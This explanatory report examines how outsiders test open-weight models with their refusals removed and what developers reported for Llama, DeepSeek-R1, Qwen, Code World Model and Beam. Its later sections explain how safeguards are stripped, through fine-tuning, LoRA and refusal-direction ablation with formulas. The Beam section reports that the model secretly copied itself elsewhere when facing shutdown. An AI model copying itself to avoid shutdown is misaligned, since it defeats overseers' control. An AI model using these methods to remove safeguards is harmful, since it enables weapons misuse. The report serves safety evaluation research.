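# Independent Tests of Open-Weight AI Models With Their Safeguards Removed

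## Open weights and the claims outsiders can test

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and others have released language models this way. Developers usually train these models before release to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or cyberattacks, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. Starting with Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, researchers outside the companies have undone it to measure what the models can do once they stop refusing. A developer that publishes weights is relying on its own estimate of how harmful the worst use of them will be, and these studies are the main way for anyone else to check that estimate.

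### What comes with the download

A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 405 billion of them. Nobody can tell in any detail what information a model contains by reading its weights, so evaluators run the model and study its answers. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that most developers of downloadable models don't release the training code and data.

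Models are trained in stages. In pre-training, a model learns patterns from an enormous body of text, and it gets most of its core knowledge at this stage, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, some of which can show a harmful request followed by a refusal. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's responses and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. If the raters prefer refusals to requests for help with a poison, this training adjusts the weights until the model tends to refuse. The model mostly keeps what it learned about poisons in pre-training, because knowledge is hard to remove once learned.

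A company that runs a model on its own servers can use more safeguards than one that releases the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four groups: limits on what the model learns, training that shapes its behavior, controls around the model such as filters on inputs and outputs, and rules about who gets access. Only a host can enforce filters and access rules. OpenAI, for example, wrote in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it can make the model refuse more broadly for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A developer cannot do this for someone running a downloaded model on a private computer. Some developers of open models also publish a separate filter model, a practice Casper and colleagues consider worthwhile, but users can choose not to run it.

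A company that hosts its own model can also withdraw a faulty update. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released the same year and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected gpt-oss, but it could not make anyone switch. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off many casual misusers, but motivated ones will find another copy.

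*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of downloadable weights. Two are that the developer cannot withdraw access or monitor use. An independent evaluator needs the other three: broader access, greater freedom to customize, and the ability to run and adapt the model locally.

### Refusal, capability and testing

A developer that releases a new model's weights and says that doing so is safe may be making any of three claims. The refusal claim is that the model refuses harmful requests. The capability claim is that the model could do little harm even if it refused nothing. The testing claim is that the developer's own staff tested the model without safeguards before release and found nothing alarming. This distinction builds on *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski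 and colleagues, 2025), which argues that companies should publish results for their models both with and without safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues accept that a model with dangerous capabilities might still be fit for release behind a well-guarded interface if it reliably refuses harmful requests, but they consider the same model clearly unsafe to release as open weights. The safety case for open weights therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Few dispute this, even among developers of open models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues, writing for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, say developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves as released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus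 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise states that worst-case assessment of open weights requires analyzing what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

The refusal claim still has some value, because many users have neither the skill nor the wish to modify a model, and for them the trained refusals remain in place. But Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the modified model, after which an unskilled user only has to download a different file.

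Outsiders can test the refusal claim directly by sending the model harmful requests and counting how many it answers. They could test a hosted model the same way, but the host may change the model between tests. If the weights are downloaded, a second laboratory can repeat the test on exactly the same model.

Testing the capability claim takes an extra step, because the evaluator must first change the weights so that the model stops refusing. The evaluator then measures how much dangerous help this stripped model can give. A high score is evidence against the developer's claim, but a low score may only mean that the evaluator failed to draw out the model's full ability.

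The testing claim is different because it concerns what people at a company did in the months before release, which the weights don't record. A diligent developer and a careless one could in principle publish identical weights. So the evidence has to come from documents, which often give little detail. After releasing Llama 3.1, Meta reported in a single sentence that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen and colleagues could not tell from this whether Meta had tested the model with or without its refusals. In separate cybersecurity tests, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", but those models still refused requests, so Bowen and colleagues concluded that some safeguards had probably stayed in place.

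Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found a report of tests under tampering for only one, gpt-oss. They warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, so outsiders can't tell from missing documentation whether such tests were run. Cryptographers are working on "proof of training", which might one day let a developer demonstrate, for example, that it left certain data out. It currently requires too much computation for models of this size, and a proof of how a model was trained would not show that anyone later tested a copy with its safeguards removed.

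An outsider can repeat the test a developer describes and compare the numbers. If they agree, the developer's account is more believable. A wide difference needs an explanation, but the outsider can't tell from it alone whether the developer skipped the test, ran it badly, or ran it on a different version of the model.

### What evaluators measure

The simplest measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues built a set of 1,111 such requests (283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks) and used a second language model to judge whether each reply complied. The compliance rate helps test the claim that a model refuses harmful requests, but it is a poor guide to danger because a model can comply and still give a wrong answer.

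Evaluators need a separate test for hazardous knowledge, and they usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test knowledge that an attacker would find useful, but most are harmless in themselves, so models seldom refuse them. Dombrowski and colleagues also counted whichever of the four options the model rated most probable as its answer, so that even a model inclined to refuse gave a usable result. Evaluators can therefore use the same scale to measure a model's knowledge as released and with its safeguards removed.

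To combine the two, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply them:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy on hazard questions

The safety gap is the stripped model's effective dangerous capability minus that of the model as released. For example, a hypothetical model might answer 60% of WMDP questions correctly in either state, but comply with 5% of harmful requests as released and 90% once stripped. Its effective dangerous capability would rise from 0.03 (0.60 × 0.05) to 0.54 (0.60 × 0.90), a safety gap of 0.51 due entirely to increased compliance.

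Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a rough proxy. It multiplies a model's willingness to answer one set of questions by its knowledge on another, so a model that does worse on truly dangerous questions than on benign ones would look more capable than it is. Guessing also inflates the result, because blind guesses among four options are right about 25% of the time. A model that knew nothing and refused nothing would still score about 0.25.

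Agentic tests resemble a real attack more closely than quizzes do. The model works through a long task, and the evaluator records how far it gets. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could find and exploit a way into a simulated company network without human help. The researchers had not planted a route in, and they ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled.

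None of these tests has human participants, so none measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. Measuring that takes both participants and a comparison group. Meta's sentence about Llama 3.1 was an uplift claim, so a WMDP score alone cannot confirm or refute it. A related idea is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already allow. If an open model only reproduces what is cheap and easy to get elsewhere, Tse and colleagues count its added risk as minimal. They also record the objection that many small increases can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

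### Testing closed models by arrangement

Outsiders depend on the developer of a closed model for a version that does not refuse requests. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators were mostly testing closed models with their safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them nothing else. Access has since improved, at least for some evaluators. One example is the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on December 2, 2026 by SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological misuse risks.

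OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of one model. Some had full production safeguards. One had the separate biological filters switched off but kept the model's trained refusals. Another, which SecureBio calls "railfree" and OpenAI never released, had neither kind of biological safeguard. On a test of whether an agent could get around the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders, the railfree variant scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of the railfree GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio could measure the capability claim this way only because OpenAI supplied the model.

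More surprisingly, the variant with its filters off refused only 2.1% of requests on the same test, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. The production variants refused every request because their filters caught what the model let through. If SecureBio had tested only those variants, it would have had no reason to suspect that the model's trained refusals had nearly vanished. If a company published such a model's weights, only the trained refusals would remain, because the filters run on the company's servers.

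OpenAI set the terms of SecureBio's access. SecureBio got access on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5, it had a single week in April 2026, and it describes only the filtering at the interface as disabled. For the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio worked with a railfree variant. OpenAI or another developer could decline to provide such a variant in the future.

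An evaluator with open weights can make the equivalent variant without asking permission and can spend months on it, but may still face hardware and legal problems. Very large models need expensive hardware. Dombrowski and colleagues, with eight high-end processors, could not apply one of their two removal methods to the 405-billion-parameter Llama. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to leave good-faith safety researchers alone, and some put legal or technical obstacles in these researchers' way.

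One clear advantage of the closed arrangement is that outsiders can report problems before release. SecureBio reported the missing refusals, and OpenAI sent back an updated variant that refused every request on the test before the model reached the public. Unless the developer of an open-weight model gives outsiders early access, they can't start testing until the day of release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

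## What developers reported before releasing the weights

Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Reflection have all published safety information about their open-weight models, but none clearly reported testing a model with its safeguards removed for dangerous capabilities. They do report far more than they used to. Meta wrote a few sentences about weapons when it released Llama 2 in 2023, while Reflection wrote about forty pages on safety for its Beam model in November 2026.

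### Llama 2 and Llama 3

In Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues wrote mostly about refusals. They sent the chat models about 2,000 adversarial prompts and had people judge how many replies were unsafe. They also reported testing whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and said the findings were marginal and had been mitigated. They did not describe these tests, say what they compared the results with, or say which version of the model they used.

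Meta claimed that it had detected no meaningful uplift for malicious actors from Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes a study of people working on attack plans with and without the model, and reports that the model gave them no significant uplift. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, are therefore too harsh when they write that Meta reported neither the methods nor the results of its evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They make a stronger point when they add that, as far as they know, Meta did not try to remove the safeguards before its evaluations.

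Meta also released a version of Llama 3 that was never trained to refuse requests. The Llama Team adds safety training after pre-training, in the same stage that teaches the model to follow instructions, and it released the 405-billion-parameter model from both before and after that stage. The earlier version is awkward to use because it doesn't behave like an assistant, but an adversary who starts from it has no refusals to remove. The Llama Team's claim that Llama 3 balances helpfulness and harmlessness much better than Llama 2 can only apply to the later version.

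### DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-2.5

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in January 2025. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a short web article, lists R1 as lacking any reported safety evaluation, and Dombrowski and colleagues make the same criticism. The criticism was correct when FAR.AI made it, because the original version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), had no safety evaluation. DeepSeek added one to the expanded version that *Nature* published in September 2025, and updated the free preprint to match in January 2026. The current version includes a safety statement and a supplement of safety tests.

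Guo and colleagues conclude that R1's own safety is at a "moderate level", comparable to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They rate it higher when DeepSeek's risk control system runs alongside it. That system is not part of the weights, so the higher rating doesn't apply to the downloaded model alone.

The supplement also reports how R1 responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its refusals. It gives the share of replies judged unsafe when testers ask a question plainly and when they wrap the same question in a jailbreak. A large rise between the two means that jailbreaks easily bypass the refusals. These tests don't change the weights, so the figures don't measure how R1 behaves after someone has modified it.

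Guo and colleagues warn that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability makes such plans more workable, and that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's protections. They list tests on public and in-house benchmarks, in several languages and with jailbreaks, but none after further fine-tuning.

Alibaba reported the least, and its evaluation may not have been of Qwen-2.5. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, the Qwen-2.5 technical report includes a brief safety evaluation in which the model seldom complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. Bowen and colleagues, in a paper with the same two lead authors, attribute what looks like the same evaluation to the model card of the earlier Qwen-2. In either case, Alibaba tested a model with its safeguards on, and the four topics did not include biological, chemical or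 cyber weapons. An outside finding that Qwen-2.5 knew a lot about nerve agents with its safeguards removed would be worrying, but it would not contradict this evaluation.

### Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is much more specific. Code World Model, or CWM, is a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code. Meta looked for abilities that could lead to four outcomes listed in its Frontier AI Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. In the two cyber outcomes, an AI breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help, or finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them. In the other two, it helps people of low or moderate skill get medium-impact biological or chemical weapons, or helps highly skilled people get high-impact biological weapons.

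CWM's developers compared it with three models that people could already download: Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, CWM solved 10 and the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully compromised any of ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. CWM had the lowest score of the four on WMDP's biology questions, at 78.1%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about working with dangerous pathogens, CWM scored 31.2%, about the same as human experts.

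Meta concluded that CWM fell within its "moderate" risk threshold and added no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem. (Meta's "moderate" is a level of risk. DeepSeek's was a level of safety.)

To get good performance out of CWM, Meta tried a range of system prompts, allowed very long answers and gave the model ten attempts at each hacking challenge, but it left the trained refusals in place. Meta says it did not try malicious fine-tuning, which would remove refusals and could also make the model better at harmful tasks, because it assumed a malicious user who "is not an expert in large language model development". This assumption is hard to defend for open weights, since one expert can publish a copy without the refusals for everyone else to use.

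Some replies also suggested that safety training had affected the scores. Meta noticed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a hacking challenge instead of attempting it. Several of these replies came from gpt-oss-120b, and Meta suggests that they may have contributed to its failure to solve any of the hard Cybench challenges. If safety training lowered the scores of CWM and its rivals by different amounts, the four models might rank differently with their safeguards removed. Meta accepts that a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning, cites OpenAI's work on gpt-oss as an example, and says it plans to include such results in future reports.

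### How Beam earned its "Limited" ratings

Beam is the first open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates it "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offense and loss of control. Under the company's own Open Safety Framework, a model is Limited if it makes no "material" difference to the balance between attackers and defenders, or to the threats that similar open models already pose. A model could therefore know a great deal about dangerous pathogens and still be Limited if other open models knew about as much.

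Beam's biology results are a case of this. Reflection ran the same tests on Beam and twelve other open models:

| Test | What it covers | Beam | Best of the 13 models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52% | 56.4% | 21.1% |
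| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with dangerous pathogens | 61% | 61% (Beam) | 31% |
| ABC-Bench Fragment Design | Planning DNA orders | 82.1% | 100% | not given |
| ABC-Bench Screening Evasion | Getting past checks on DNA orders | 27.9% | 46.2% | not given |

Beam scored highest on the pathogen test, at about twice the expert score. Reflection still calls its contribution to biological weapons capability immaterial, partly because four other models scored at least 60% on the same test. That follows from the definition, but the standard changes as new models come out. When Meta assessed CWM, the best model in its comparison scored 48.1% on the pathogen test, though the two companies may have used different versions, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Both developers could say that their model added little to what was available, even though the available models had improved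 by about twelve points between the two assessments. Critics of marginal risk warn that such small increases add up.

Reflection also ran a small trial in which 20 participants without a science background had five hours to plan, on paper only, the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten could use Beam and ten Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, with no other help. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total points. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes only that neither model offers novices material uplift.

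The trial doesn't fully support even that conclusion. No group worked with only the internet, so the trial didn't measure how much either model added to what novices could find online by themselves. The participants also used a version of Beam that could still refuse requests. In Reflection's conversation tests, Beam refused or redirected 83.3% of harmful requests about biological weapons, compared with 63.0% for Kimi K3. Some Beam users may have scored zero because the model wouldn't help them, and a version with its refusals removed would not have that limitation.

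The main evidence on chemical weapons is a quiz, the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP. Beam answered 62.4% correctly, and scores across the models compared ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection used the same scoring method as Dombrowski and colleagues, so refusals could not lower the score. It concluded that Beam's knowledge was comparable to that of other open models and did not go beyond general, publicly available science.

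The cyber rating is based on 50 private hacking challenges from the security company Irregular. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, and failed the single expert challenge. Reflection says these results fit a capable assistant for standard exploits, not an autonomous attacker. It also acknowledges that the software it used to run Beam was not tuned for security work, and that better software would probably raise the scores. In Irregular's own evaluation, Beam completed none of the long, multi-stage scenarios. Irregular judged that Beam made no real difference to the threat from cyberattacks "in its tested form", but anyone can modify the model.

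Loss of control concerns what a model does of its own accord. An automated auditor put Beam through 16 simulated situations, 20 times each. In one, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job, and it began copying itself to an outside workspace without telling anyone, usually after acknowledging that this was not allowed. Reflection rated the risk Limited because such behavior was uncommon across the audits and seemed aimed at finishing the task rather than at survival.

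Reflection describes no test of a Beam variant with its refusals removed. The closest test it describes was by Gray Swan, a security company whose automated attacker tried up to 200 times per scenario to get Beam to help. The attacker succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, and in most of the others. Like DeepSeek's jailbreaks, these attacks used prompts and did not change the weights.

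Refusals had little effect on several of the biology scores, so removing them would probably not change those results much. Beam refused 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions, and leaving those out raises its accuracy only from 37.9% to 39.8%. It refused one attempt at fragment design and none at screening evasion. The bigger gaps are the human trial, the hacking challenges (for which Reflection gives no refusal rate), and any training meant to make Beam better at causing harm. Such training matters because Reflection itself recommends Beam as a base for fine-tuning.

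Reflection may also have already had a less restricted version of Beam to test. The company trained two "teacher" models from the same starting point, one for coding and other skills and one for safety, and then combined what they had learned to make Beam. The first teacher did not go through the dedicated safety training, so hazard tests on it would have given Reflection a rough idea of what Beam could do without refusals. The company reports no such tests.

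Even with its safeguards on, Beam answers many dangerous requests. On a SecureBio benchmark, it refused 64.6% of the 398 biology requests that a general-purpose model is supposed to refuse, the second-best result of the 13 models. Reflection prefers to quote its own tests, which cover 15 kinds of harm and in which Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests.

### The case for reporting both results

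Bowen and colleagues want results from both before and after mitigations because either one alone can hide a problem. They illustrate this with four closed models. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, each answered 70–75% of WMDP's chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with 10–15%. A company would have concealed GPT-4o's weak refusals by publishing only the knowledge scores, or o1's knowledge by publishing only its refusal rate.

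This was a demonstration, not a safety assessment. It used 39 dangerous requests, and *Mind the Mitigation Gap* describes its cutoffs for acceptable knowledge and compliance as arbitrary. With a cutoff of 60% on the chemistry questions, Bowen and colleagues would consider GPT-4o unfit for any release until OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but with a cutoff of 80%, all four models might be acceptable.

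Bowen and colleagues also consider the objection that a developer needs only one convincing argument for safety. If a model can't do serious harm even when it refuses nothing, there is no need to measure its refusals. They answer that refusal rates still show whether the same safeguards would be good enough for a later, more dangerous model. For open weights the objection seems mostly right, since the result without safeguards is the one that matters. But it doesn't help DeepSeek and Alibaba, which published refusal tests and left that result out.

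Another reply is that no test finds everything a model can do, so a reassuring result before mitigations may be misleading. Bowen and colleagues accept this and suggest treating each result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities and leaving a safety margin. This limitation is a better reason to test more thoroughly than to skip testing.

Building a version of a model that refuses nothing also raises a security concern, because someone might steal that version. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with this. The concern matters much less when the company is about to publish the weights, because outsiders will be able to make the same version themselves within days.

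Some details may be too sensitive to publish. In these cases, Bowen and colleagues propose that the developer disclose only whether the model crossed a stated threshold and give the full results to a government body in confidence. They would like the law to require this. When they wrote in early 2025, the second draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers already called for a comparison of risk with and without mitigations.

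### Which claims an outsider could contradict

To contradict a claim, an outsider has to know what the developer tested and what result would count against the claim. The refusal claims are fairly easy to check, but most of the claims about weapons are too vague. Meta's claim about CWM is the main exception, because Meta named its comparison models and used several public benchmarks. An outsider could remove the safeguards from all four models, rerun those benchmarks and see whether CWM still scored no higher than the other three.

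| Model | Developer's conclusion | Version tested | Compared with | Could an outsider contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Weapons findings were marginal and mitigated | Not stated | Nothing stated | No. Meta described no test. |
| Llama 3.1 | No meaningful uplift for malicious actors | Not stated | People working without the model | Partly. It would take a new study with human participants. |
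| DeepSeek-R1 | "Moderate" safety, higher with the risk control system | Safeguards on | GPT-4o and other leading models | Yes for refusals. DeepSeek made no claim about a modified R1. |
| Qwen-2.5 (possibly Qwen-2) | Low compliance on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy | Safeguards on | Nothing stated | Yes for refusals on those topics. There is no weapons claim to test. |
| Code World Model | No frontier risk beyond the existing ecosystem | Safeguards on | Three named open models | Yes, on the public benchmarks. |
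| Beam, refusals | Refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests | Safeguards on | Other open models | Yes, once Reflection publishes the test set as promised. |
| Beam, risk ratings | "Limited" in all four categories | Safeguards on | Up to twelve other open models | Partly. Outsiders can check the scores, but Reflection gives no figure for a "material" change. |

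## How refusal behavior is removed

An outsider has to change the weights of Code World Model or Beam before testing what the model can do without refusals. Researchers mostly do this either by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliant answers or by finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and editing the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. Both methods aim to remove refusals without changing the model's knowledge. If the change also damages the model, its scores on hazard tests may be too low.

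### Fine-tuning on compliant answers

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the request and on what it has written so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

P(reply) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × …

In fine-tuning, the trainer pairs requests with compliant answers and adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. The model then tends to comply with harmful requests that were not among the examples, too.

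Training on very few examples can remove refusal behavior. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper on building safety into pre-training, cites experiments in which ten adversarial examples were enough. It also cites an explanation by Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. Suppose a model answers a question about poisons by starting with an apology 99% of the time and with the start of an answer 1% of the time. If the model knows the chemistry, the later tokens of a correct answer are already fairly probable once the answer has begun, so further training only has to raise the probabilities of the first few tokens.

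Teaching the model chemistry it had never seen would take much more training, because the later tokens of a correct answer would be improbable as well. A few dozen examples can't supply a whole field of knowledge. So if a model answers hazard questions correctly after such brief training on other material, it almost certainly contained that knowledge when the developer released it.

*Beyond Safe Data* also describes a theory by Ji and colleagues, who compare aligned models to something elastic. In their account, because safety training uses far less data than pre-training, further fine-tuning lets the model spring back toward its pretrained behavior. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces a broader idea to an earlier study called LIMA: alignment training mostly changes the style of a model's output and not its core capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation,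 finds evidence compatible with this idea in some models, but no proof that training after pre-training affects only style.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless examples can teach a model the same shift from refusing to complying as harmful ones. A business adapting an open model to its own work could therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues include this case in their tests because the business might publish the adapted model or offer it to the public.

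### What LoRA changes about the cost

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and requires storing several extra numbers for each one during training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In place of a weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one.

As an illustration, if W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. If B has 10 columns and A has 10 rows, together they contain 80,000, or 0.5% as many. The trainer stores the extra numbers only for the add-on. The hardware still has to hold and run the full model, so fine-tuning a model with hundreds of billions of parameters remains expensive, but much less so than before.

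An add-on takes little compute to train, but it can make only a limited kind of change to each matrix. That limit seems to matter little for refusals, which a very small change can remove.

### Finding the refusal direction

The second method is refusal ablation, popularly known as "abliteration". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

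A model represents the text of a prompt internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Each layer of the network computes an output from the current lists and adds it to them. A list of several thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a consistent difference between the activations for two groups of prompts is then a direction in that space.

Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

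r = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / length of that difference

Dividing by the length makes r a unit vector, which records only a direction. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The second result rules out the possibility that erasing the direction only broke something the model needed in order to refuse.

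To erase r from an activation x, one subtracts the part of x that points along r:

x' = x − (r · x) r

This changes the activations while the model runs. A permanent version changes the weights, replacing each matrix W that adds to the activations with

W' = W − r rᵀ W

The edited matrix's output has no component along r, whatever the input. The method needs no training, so it takes little compute. The subtracted part, r rᵀ W, has rank one, so even a rank-one LoRA adapter could represent it.

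### A worked example

If a model's activations had only two numbers, the average might be (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference would be (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, would give r = (1, 0).

The harmful average has a component of 3 along r. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). The harmless average has a component of 1, and subtracting 1 × (1, 0) from (1, 1) also leaves (0, 1). The two averages are now identical, so later layers process them the same way. In this small model, the weight edit sets the top row of each matrix to zero.

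The example also shows how ablation can do damage. The harmless average moved from (1, 1) to (0, 1), although nobody wanted to change how the model handles harmless requests. Suppose that average came from two types of harmless request, questions about baking at (0, 1) and questions about treating burns at (2, 1). Ablation puts both at (0, 1), so the model can no longer distinguish them.

A real model has thousands of other dimensions in which the two questions would still differ, so the loss is usually much smaller. But r may represent more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" because of its effect on the model's behavior, and they acknowledge that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". They found that removing it had little effect on most general benchmarks, except TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

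Some of that loss comes from an imprecise choice of direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that stop refusals while changing harmless replies as little as possible. Ablating the usual direction, the difference between averages, cut the TruthfulQA score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from 70.8 to 63.3, while ablating their direction cut it to 67.9. Across seven models, their method reduced the loss by 40% on average.

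*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) points to the shift in the harmless average as a separate fault. Plain ablation sets every activation to zero along r, but activations for harmless requests normally have a nonzero value there. A variant called affine concept editing accounts for this offset. In the example, it would move the harmful average to (1, 1) and leave the harmless average where it was. On RWKV, a recurrent model built differently from the transformers behind most chatbots, the affine version stayed coherent, while plain ablation produced nonsense from which an evaluator could learn nothing about the model's knowledge.

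### Whether refusal has only one direction

Later researchers have found that the "single direction" in Arditi and colleagues' title is too simple. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions in the same model that control refusal, and whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions in positive amounts, so it holds infinitely many directions, each of which controls refusal. They also found directions that work independently, meaning that intervening on one leaves the other's effect largely unchanged.

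A model can have many directions, any one of which can be erased to stop most refusals. This is consistent with the practical finding that one edit can be enough.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examines refusals on safety grounds as well as refusals of requests that are too vague, exceed a model's abilities, or treat it as human. The researchers computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the directions had much the same effect on whether a model refused. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model phrased the refusal. For example, one direction produced refusals that mentioned law and safety, while another produced terse expressions of confusion.

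Removing the directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the other categories. Removing a direction computed from a mix of all 11 sets worked more broadly, turning 70–87% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues tested three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

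If the evaluator computes the refusal direction from too narrow a set of harmful requests, the edited model might go on refusing others. The evaluator therefore has to measure compliance on the relevant topics after the edit to check that it worked. Refusals to answer questions unrelated to the hazard hardly matter for the evaluation.

The wording of replies can also mislead. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, into parts. Ablating the part tied to dangerous content in a late layer changed some first-person refusals into third-person warnings that the request was dangerous. A scoring program that looked only for phrases like "I cannot" would count these warnings as compliance, even though they don't help an attacker.

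Ablation also does not necessarily stop a model from recognizing harm. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model can keep representing a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar separation in OLMo-3, an open model from the nonprofit Ai2. Ablation reduced its refusal rate on the test requests from 25% to zero, but its score on moral judgments changed by only 0.02. The two averages in the worked example became indistinguishable because that model had no other information to use, whereas OLMo-3 evidently has some.

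### Models that reason before they answer

The 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied start their answer immediately, so whether they refuse has to be determined by the time they write the first token. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a chain of thought first, and refusal can be determined during it.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether four open reasoning models determine whether to refuse before they begin reasoning. They used 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generating five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers from different chains did, which would not happen if the outcome were fixed before the reasoning began.

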